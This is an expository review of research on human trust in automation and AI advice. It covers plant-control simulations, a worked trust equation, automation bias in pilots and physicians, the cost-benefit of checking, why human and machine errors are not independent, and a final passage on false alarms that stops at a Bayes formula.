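Muir and Moray, like Lee and Moray, used a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant in which operators ran pumps and a heater. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), Lee and Moray's participants controlled two pumps and one heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately.

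Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each of those trials. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's output.

When collecting these ratings, Lee and Moray told participants to "assess the plant's performance" on four criteria, one of which was trust. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) quotes these instructions and warns that the wording may have led participants to tie their trust to the plant's performance more closely than they otherwise would have.

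Whether people used the automatic controls depended on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine. In the second of four plant experiments that John Lee (1992) reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, operators rated both. They tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in running the plant by hand, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. For example, an operator who rates her trust in a pump's automatic control at 6 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 8 would probably run it by hand, while a colleague with the same trust but a self-confidence of 4 would probably leave it on automatic. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use.

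Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that performed exactly as well, because it was based on the participants' own behaviour. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust more among drivers in a city they knew well than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

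An operator who takes over a pump by hand also cannot see whether the automatic controller has recovered. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust may not recover fully when reliability improves. For the same reason, two operators who start with nearly the same trust can come to differ. The one who leaves the automation on sees it work and trusts it more, while the one who takes over has no such experience to change his mind.

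### Working through the model

Lee and Moray summarised how trust changed in an equation. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give its coefficients. Multiplied out, it reads:

trust now = 0.570 × trust on the last trial
− 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault on the last trial
+ 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance on the last trial

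Trust is scored from 1 to 10, and performance from 0 to 100% of the plant's maximum. The fault score is 0 when there is no fault, and rises from 1 to 4 as the pump's average departure from the operator's setting grows from 15% to 35%. The first term means a person carries over 57% of the previous trial's trust, so trust has some inertia.

As an illustration, suppose the plant has been running at 80% for many trials, so that trust has settled at 9.1. A fault of size 4 then cuts performance to 60%. The operator carries over 0.570 × 9.1, or 5.2, from the earlier trust. Current performance adds 3.7, the previous trial's performance subtracts 1.0, and the fault subtracts 0.740 × 4, or 3.0, which leaves trust at 4.9. The table continues the calculation for a fault that lasts one trial and for one that nobody repairs.

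| Trial | Trust when the fault lasts one trial | Trust when the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 (fault appears) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 2.9 |

After a repair, about three-quarters of the lost trust returns on the next trial, and the rest returns over several more. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling for several trials, even though the pump gets no worse, and would settle at about 2.7. A person whose trust lags like this will rely too much on a machine that has just deteriorated and too little on one that has just improved.

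The equation summarizes averages from one simulated plant. Because it is linear, it can produce values outside the scale, and it always returns trust to its old level after a repair, although people's trust does not always recover fully. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), Guo and Yang predicted people's ratings better with a model in which trust stabilizes as a person gains experience with the same robot. Still, later evidence supports the equation's basic idea that trust moves gradually from its last value. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) tracked people supervising an autonomous system and found that a model of this simple kind was a reasonable approximation.

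Raeth and Reising wanted to predict how much work a combat pilot would hand to a computer. They added danger to the equation because they reasoned that trust recovers less when more is at stake. They ran their version on an imaginary bombing mission but did not test it on pilots.

### Which mistakes cost the most trust

Yang and colleagues measured how much trust people gained and lost from single pieces of advice. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then took 40 memory tests. In each test, they chose between a picture they had seen and a similar one they had not. A computer then recommended an answer, and they could change theirs. After learning whether their final answer was right, they rated their trust from 0 to 100.

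Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so one bad recommendation cancelled out roughly three good ones. Participants got immediate feedback on every decision, and they still learned to trust a more reliable computer more. Average trust after the last test was 57 for a computer that was right 70% of the time, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%.

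Participants also judged the computer partly by how things turned out for them. When they had first chosen correctly, wrong advice lowered their trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and ended up wrong, but by only 3.7 if they kept their own answer, even though the computer had made the same mistake. If professionals react in the same way, a crew that catches a machine's error in time may be too forgiving of it. The throttles closing on earlier flights of the Turkish Airlines 737 was an error of this kind.

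Early errors may do lasting damage to trust. Lee and See cite research in which people who first met unreliable automation still trusted it less after it improved, while trust held up better when the automation began well and then declined. People who expect a machine to be perfect may also stop using it when they find that it is not. The predictability of a fault can matter more than its size, since a small erratic fault reduced trust more than a large constant one.

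The evidence that obvious mistakes reduce trust more is weaker. In Yang's experiment, wrong advice lowered trust slightly more when participants had known the answer themselves (5.0 points, against 4.2 when they had not), but the difference could be due to chance. An error that nobody notices cannot reduce trust, however much harm it does. Operators lost little trust in the Therac-25 when it displayed an underdose after delivering a massive overdose.

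Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) showed in *Algorithm Aversion* that people may avoid a machine after seeing it err. Participants could tie their pay to forecasts made by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

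Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did.

The two results are compatible because Logg's participants mostly judged advice without having watched the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's became averse to algorithms after seeing them make errors. Together, they suggest people may start out too willing to follow a machine and then abandon it too readily. The findings on Logg's forecasters are also consistent with the plant experiments, in which people with more confidence in their own ability were less inclined to use automatic control.

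### When evidence fails to change people's minds

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong when patients' recoveries contradicted it. The researchers recruited physicians online for two experiments and analysed the answers of 223. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The AI labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for everyone.

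In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both was 50.

Their own choices helped hide the AI's error. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because more of them had received the drug. A physician who counted recoveries by label would think the AI had been right. To see that the label made no difference, the physician would have to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

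In the second experiment, the error made by the 118 physicians was harder to excuse. Here 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the drug was useless. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "low sensitivity" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct answer was zero. Most of the "low sensitivity" patients went untreated, and about 70% of those recovered, so the physicians had seen good evidence against the drug.

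The task was easier than real practice because the feedback was immediate and complete, but harder because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label could be a sensible response to that uncertainty, especially as doctors learn to follow established classifications. They had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels they did not attribute to an AI, so the result may reflect deference to classifications in general. It is still worrying that the physicians' estimates of the drug's effect also followed the labels, since they could have based those estimates on what they had just seen.

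Outside the laboratory, people usually have worse evidence of how reliable a machine is. Suppose a doctor consults a tool 20 times a day on 200 days a year, and it makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses. She would meet one such mistake every two and a half years on average, and might not recognise it. The patient may be harmed only weeks later, when someone else is treating him, and the illness may seem to explain the harm, as it did to the cancer doctor in Marietta. She may also learn little when the tool is right, because a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered without it.

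People's reliance on a machine also affects the evidence they get about its accuracy. If doctors treat every patient a tool flags, they never see what would have happened to those patients without treatment. If they investigate only the patients it flags, they may never find the ones it missed. Routine use of the sepsis warning model at US hospitals did not reveal that it was missing most cases.

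Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) note in *Understanding Is Key*, their study of a real-world automated system, that almost all experiments on trust in automation have used simulations, and that it is unclear how far the results transfer to real work. This is a reason for caution about applying the plant experiments to hospitals or control rooms.

### Trust in an AI that looks for polyps

*When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) about software that highlights possible polyps on the live video. In trials, this software has helped doctors find more adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous), but results in everyday practice have been mixed. Barkun and colleagues thought that doctors' trust in the software, and how much of the searching they left to it, might explain the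 difference.

Two of the kinds of trust identified in the interviews resemble Lee and See's grounds for trust. The endoscopists considered whether the software could find important polyps and whether it fitted into their work. False alerts reduced their trust on the second point and sometimes led them to switch the software off. Another kind was trust in what the software might become. Some endoscopists doubted the current version but kept using it because they expected better ones, or perhaps because they did not want to seem resistant to progress.

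The early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert and described the software as extra eyes. Mid-career doctors searched for themselves and used it as a safety net. Most late-career doctors stopped using it because they saw little benefit and found the alerts distracting, although several tried it again every few months.

This pattern roughly fits the self-confidence rule, since experienced doctors have more reason to trust their own eyes. But 13 interviews cannot show that career stage causes the difference, and Barkun and colleagues call the findings preliminary. The late-career doctors may have been right that the software added little for them. To tell whether they trusted it too little, researchers would have to count the polyps these doctors missed without it.

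### Does trust predict reliance?

Muir and Moray found a strong positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Stephanie Drzakowski had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives with an optional automatic screener, and those who trusted the screener more used it more. Designers and hospital managers might conclude that they can infer how people will use a machine by asking how much they trust it.

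In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, 105 physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between neutral and "somewhat reliable". Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug, and doctors who doubted the AI also tended to follow its labels. This is weak evidence that trust is irrelevant, because the researchers asked only one question about the AI's reliability, at the end of the task. But it does show that people may not act cautiously even when they give a machine a modest rating.

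Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed the studies that had measured both trust and reliance and concluded that the two are not strongly correlated. She objected to researchers using one as a stand-in for the other. In her experiments, people managing a simulated warehouse or looking for hostile ships used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. How hard the task felt also affected their choice.

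People can act against their stated preferences about automation. Lee and See cite a 2002 study in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids' help.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies compared. In John Lee's experiments, operators could switch between manual and automatic control and repeatedly rated their trust and self-confidence, so his model could include changes within each person. Vinas and colleagues compared different people on a single rating, and the physicians in their study had no better source of information about the patients. Trust is more likely to show in behaviour when people have a practical alternative to the machine. A nurse on a busy ward may not have one, so a manager who wants to know whether staff would follow a tool's wrong advice should present wrong advice in a simulation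 and record what they do.

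## Why do people miss or follow a machine's mistakes?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have made machines fail on purpose and recorded what people do. People miss a machine's mistakes mainly when other work competes for their attention, and they often follow wrong advice even with better evidence in front of them. Professionals make both errors, at rates that vary widely with the task. Some of this reliance is sensible, because checking takes time and most checks find nothing wrong. But a person checking a machine may catch far fewer of its mistakes than their own error rate would suggest.

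### Missing a failure while doing something else

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

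After about 20 minutes, people using a system whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. High reliability alone cannot explain this, because some of the constant systems performed poorly throughout. Changes in reliability may prompt people to keep checking.

People caught malfunctions very efficiently when watching for them was their only task, however reliable the system was. This is some evidence against Bainbridge's view that people can't do this kind of monitoring, at least in short sessions at a desk. The participants monitored badly when they also had to fly a simulated aircraft, and pilots, nurses and control room operators nearly always have other tasks.

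### Following advice that the instruments contradict

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people working with and without an automated aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights lasting a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

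Half the students had only the instruments, and the other half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events with no prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
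| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong prompts, and 23% followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the 65% and the 41% as a warning to pilots but did not mention that the students with the aid did better over the whole session. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the students without it on the 88 ordinary events, and about six fewer on the other 12.

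If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop being worth having once it failed on about 20% of events. That figure assumes that all errors are equally serious, but in a cockpit, missing one engine fire matters more than missing many routine radio calls. The scoring was also slightly uneven, since any response to an unprompted event counted as noticing it, while ordinary events required the correct response.

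The aid was right about 94% of the time, but the students estimated its reliability at about 81% on average. Their trust, in Lee and See's sense, was a little too low, so overestimating the aid does not explain why they followed it when the gauges beside it showed that it was wrong.

Airline pilots have made the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

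### Where attention goes

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and argued that complacency and automation bias both depend on where attention goes. Researchers had tended to treat complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a shortcut in decision-making. When a person has several tasks, the automated one can usually wait, so they turn their attention to the manual ones. Someone who has stopped looking at a gauge will miss a problem that the machine does not flag, and may act on a wrong prompt because they never saw the reading that contradicts it.

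Their review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions did not prevent it.

Later experiments found that people who act on wrong advice may not have checked all the contrary evidence, may have seen it and dismissed it, or may have looked at it without taking it in. The 747 pilots whose eyes Sarter and colleagues tracked looked without taking it in: they read a mode label but did not work out what it meant. Telling people to check the gauges does not help those who already look at them.

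Skitka also suggested social reasons, which Aviation Today lists: people choose whatever takes the least effort, try less hard when they share a job, feel less responsible for a shared result, and defer to authority. People can treat a computer as the colleague or the authority. A pilot who has not followed events closely may also doubt his own understanding before he doubts the machine.

Some results from the 1999 experiment fit poorly with both kinds of explanation. If the aid had freed attention for steering, students with the aid should have steered better than those without it, but they did not. They also reported putting in just as much effort. Self-reports of effort are weak evidence, but these don't support the idea that people with automation knowingly slack off.

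### When rare checking is sensible

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". A person cannot watch several instruments at once, so even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures.

It may be best to check a reliable machine's output only rarely. Suppose that a check takes one minute and always catches an error, and that an uncaught error takes 500 minutes to put right. If the machine errs once in 100 cases, each check saves 500 ÷ 100 = 5 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, each check saves only half a minute on average, which is less than the minute it takes. The time saved equals the time spent when the machine errs once in 500 cases.

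On these figures, checking every output of a very reliable machine wastes time, so it is sensible to stop checking, even though the unchecked machine will one day cause a loss of 500 minutes.

The sum assumes, however, that the person who spends the minute also bears the loss. In a hospital, the doctor spends the minute but the patient suffers most of the harm. Suppose the doctor bears a tenth of the loss, in extra work, distress or risk to her career.

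| Machine's errors | Minutes saved per check, counting the whole loss | Minutes saved per check, counting the doctor's tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 500 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

When a machine's error rate is between one in 50 and one in 500, checking is worthwhile for doctor and patient together but not for the doctor alone. Rarely checking in that range may be rational for her and still be a serious failure of the system she works in. A nurse who spends a minute checking one pump also has less time for other patients, so a hospital that wants more checking has to give staff time for it.

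Fear of blame may be another reason people follow a machine's mistakes. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* describes an experiment in which people judged a fictional doctor whose patient was harmed by chemotherapy. The versions of the story differed in whether the hospital's AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had accepted its recommendation. The researchers concluded that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability in such judgements. If courts and employers judge doctors the same way, a doctor who suspects that the AI is wrong may have a personal reason to follow it.

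Researchers have tried to test directly whether people check automation too rarely. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that rates how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made it less efficient.

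In that model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas reliability is decisive in the calculation above. Whether an operator is judged complacent can therefore depend on which standard the researcher uses. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to any study that infers complacency only from missed failures. It is a weaker defence of the 1999 students, who usually pressed the wrong button even though a gauge in front of them showed the right answer.

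### When the advice to a doctor is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 20% and 46%. Experience helped somewhat, but the most experienced still got more than half of those images wrong.

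In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked whether training helps doctors catch an AI's mistakes. Between June and August 2025, they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that taught them to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary references. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

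Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases. Doctors given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, and their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1%. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the difference in average scores understates the effect of those errors. If both groups scored the same on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

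In the trial, a 20-hour course and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT's advice were not enough to protect these doctors from its errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT with errors in half its answers is worse than not using it.

Wrong advice can also shift a person's judgement partway towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view, working under time pressure on half the images each time. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time an expert who had been right alone gave way to a wrong estimate from the AI. That rate is within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

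The study also measured anchoring, which is the pull that a number exerts on a person's own estimate. Researchers often express it as a weight:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI gives 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the pathologist has moved half of the way towards the AI's figure, a weight of 0.5. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. The pathologists gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and more when they were short of time. Under time pressure they did not follow wrong AI advice more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts, and those who were surer of their first estimate, relied on the AI less.

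Moving halfway toward the AI's advice is reasonable if the advice is about as good as the pathologist's own judgement and does not have the same faults. But the pathologist also moves when the AI is wrong, and may have no way to know when it is.

### Advice that people adapt

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from doctors who treat sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each and asked them how much fluid and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure to give. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. The AI advice came from a real model, so the researchers did not make up its errors. They had already found that the model did worse on complex cases than on ordinary ones.

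Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, although a doctor who followed every recommendation would have done so only 31.8% of the time. The physicians often chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, with a little more fluid or a little less of the drug, which Sivaraman and colleagues call adapting the advice. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think a specific recommendation prompted some doctors to reconsider the case. One participant wrote that it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

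Adapting did not remove ordinary overreliance. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Physicians with a recommendation also made the optimal choice more often than unaided physicians, 56.3% versus 47.1% of the time, but this difference could be due to chance. When the AI instead listed treatments to avoid, physicians made the optimal choice only 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than with the single recommendation.

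The result differs from the mammography trial's partly because the tasks differ. A radiologist choosing a category must accept or reject the whole suggestion, whereas a doctor adjusting fluids can accept part of it. Intensive care doctors also treat sepsis constantly and have strong views on it. The share of wrong advice that people follow therefore varies with the decision and the people making it, and a figure from one kind of decision may be badly wrong for another.

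### What planted errors cannot show

In most of these trials, researchers planted the errors, so the results are hard to apply to a working hospital. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half the cases contained serious mistakes, far more than a tool that doctors kept using would be likely to make. Such a high error rate could make participants suspicious and less likely to follow wrong advice than doctors in practice. But participants with no patient in front of them also have less reason to be careful, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

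The errors planted in trials may also differ from those that medical AI makes. Planted errors are usually plausible but false suggestions. According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, 76.6% of the severely harmful mistakes that researchers found in medical AI models were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend an important test or treatment. Trials that plant false diagnoses do not measure how often doctors notice omissions, and the 41% result for the 1999 students suggests that people may be poor at noticing them.

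A doctor who agrees with a wrong machine may have reached the same answer independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, while in the others it ran unseen in the background.

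The doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. This 17-point gap could be due to chance. Most of the agreement would probably have happened anyway, because the cases that misled the AI also misled the doctors. Counting every match as automation bias would more than triple the apparent effect.

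Studies of real care can examine errors that researchers did not plant. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on an LLM that advised clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators reviewed nearly 1,500 of its responses and judged that 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and not to act on the other 48, so they seem to have followed at least part of the potentially harmful advice in 58% of cases. But the evaluators had to judge afterwards whether clinicians had adopted the advice, and some clinicians might have chosen the same treatment without it.

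### Why a human check is not independent

Hospitals and regulators often rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. The protection this gives depends on whether the person and the machine make mistakes independently.

Suppose an AI misses 5% of the tumours on a set of scans and a radiologist working alone misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the radiologist also misses 10% of the tumours that the AI missed, so together they miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of all the tumours. Out of 1,000 tumours, the AI misses 50 and the radiologist finds 45 of those.

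Now suppose that in 60% of the AI's misses the radiologist simply accepts that the scan is clear. That accounts for 30 of the 50. She reads the other 20 scans properly and misses 10% of those, which is two. The pair misses 32 tumours in 1,000, or 3.2%, more than six times as many as the independent calculation predicts. In general:

share missed by the pair = AI's miss rate × [share followed + (1 − share followed) × person's miss rate]

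The next table applies this to the same AI and to one that misses only 1%.

| Share of the AI's misses that the radiologist follows | Missed per 1,000 tumours, AI misses 5% | Missed per 1,000 tumours, AI misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 14 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 32 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 45.5 | 9.1 |

A better AI still helps. Even if people relied on it enough to follow 90% of its misses, person and AI together would miss nine tumours in 1,000, far fewer than 32. But a hospital that multiplied the person's error rate by the AI's would expect only one. As the AI improves, the person contributes less, because there are fewer errors to catch and less reason to look for them.

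The checks at UCSF failed because of the same dependence. It can arise even when the person never sees the machine's answer, because a small or faint tumour is hard for both to detect. In the Spanish consultations, doctors who could not see the AI's wrong suggestion still gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. A radiologist who shared the AI's errors at that rate would miss about 19 of the 50 tumours it missed, even without being influenced by it.

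The calculation leaves out false alarms and treats the radiologist's 10% as fixed, though a person who expects the AI to find everything may read less carefully throughout. Hospitals could count how many of the machine's known misses people catch while working with it, which separate tests of the AI and the staff will not show.

### What fluent advice changes

Most older automation is easy to check. A student in the 1999 experiment only had to look at a gauge. A doctor who consults an LLM gets several paragraphs containing a diagnosis, reasons for and against it, recommended tests and perhaps references. Any of these may be wrong while the rest are right, and the errors are as well written as the correct parts.

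Checking therefore takes longer. In the earlier calculation, a one-minute check was worth making if the machine erred more than once in 500 cases. If it takes ten minutes to confirm an LLM's answer, the check is worth making only if the LLM errs more than once in 50. At one error in 100, a careful doctor who valued everyone's time equally would no longer check every answer. She would need a way to choose which ones to check, and whether an answer sounds right, the obvious test, is a poor guide when wrong answers sound right too.

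References can help readers catch a machine's mistakes, but only if they open them. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models, with search turned off, for 300 references on the care of critically ill neurological patients. They warn that fabricated or inaccurate citations in this field may be hard to detect without deliberate checking. A tool that searches the literature and links each claim to its supporting passage makes checking quicker. But a list of references can make an answer look as if someone has already checked it.

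In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, some trainees said that fluent, plausible answers from a large language model (LLM) could cause bias. Three said they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by an LLM in a real case. Most of the trainees had caught an LLM giving false information, contradicting itself or inventing references. Trainees also thought that the wide range of problems in general practice, and having few colleagues on hand, made it more tempting to accept a suggestion without checking it.

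NEJM Clinician calls this vulnerability a "fluency trap", but the trial it describes did not test the effect of fluency, because both groups of doctors read fluent text and only its accuracy differed. The radiologists in the mammography trial followed a wrong category shown without any prose, and the 1999 students followed a short prompt, so people can follow a machine's mistakes without fluent text. To find out whether fluency makes the problem worse, researchers could give one group of doctors a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and another group the same diagnosis with a fluent paragraph, then record how long each group spent checking and how often it accepted the diagnosis.

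The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Half saw the AI's decision with an explanation, and half saw only the decision. The explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model.

Fluent advice does not always persuade, however. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access could have had better answers than their own, but they mostly did not benefit from them. Current models are stronger, so doctors probably lose more now by leaving good advice unused. A doctor who cannot easily tell a right answer from a wrong one will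 sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice. Warning her to be more sceptical would reduce the first mistake but increase the second.

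## Why do people ignore alarms?

People ignore alarms mainly because most of the alarms they hear are false or call for no action. Even an accurate sensor usually produces more false alarms than real ones when the event it detects is rare. In experiments, frequent false alarms make people slower and less accurate. But air traffic controllers have coped with many false alerts, and doctors who dismiss a warning are often right.

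### Where to set the threshold

An alarm turns an uncertain measurement into a yes or a no. A heart monitor sounds when the heart rate passes a limit, but a racing heart may mean the patient is in danger or that she has just walked to the bathroom. No limit separates these cases perfectly. If the hospital lowers the limit, the monitor catches more emergencies but also sounds more often for harmless changes.

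Designers tend to set alarm thresholds low because missing an emergency seems worse than raising a false alarm. The extra false alarms can lead people to disregard the machine, which Shlomo Breznitz called the "cry-wolf" effect in the 1980s. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) warned in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers do not always realise this. They also cited a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if false alarms are fairly uncommon.

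### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose one case in 1,000 is an emergency, and an alarm catches 99% of emergencies but also sounds in 5% of harmless cases. In 100,000 cases, the alarm sounds for 99 of the 100 emergencies and for 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about one in 51.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any alarm:

predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

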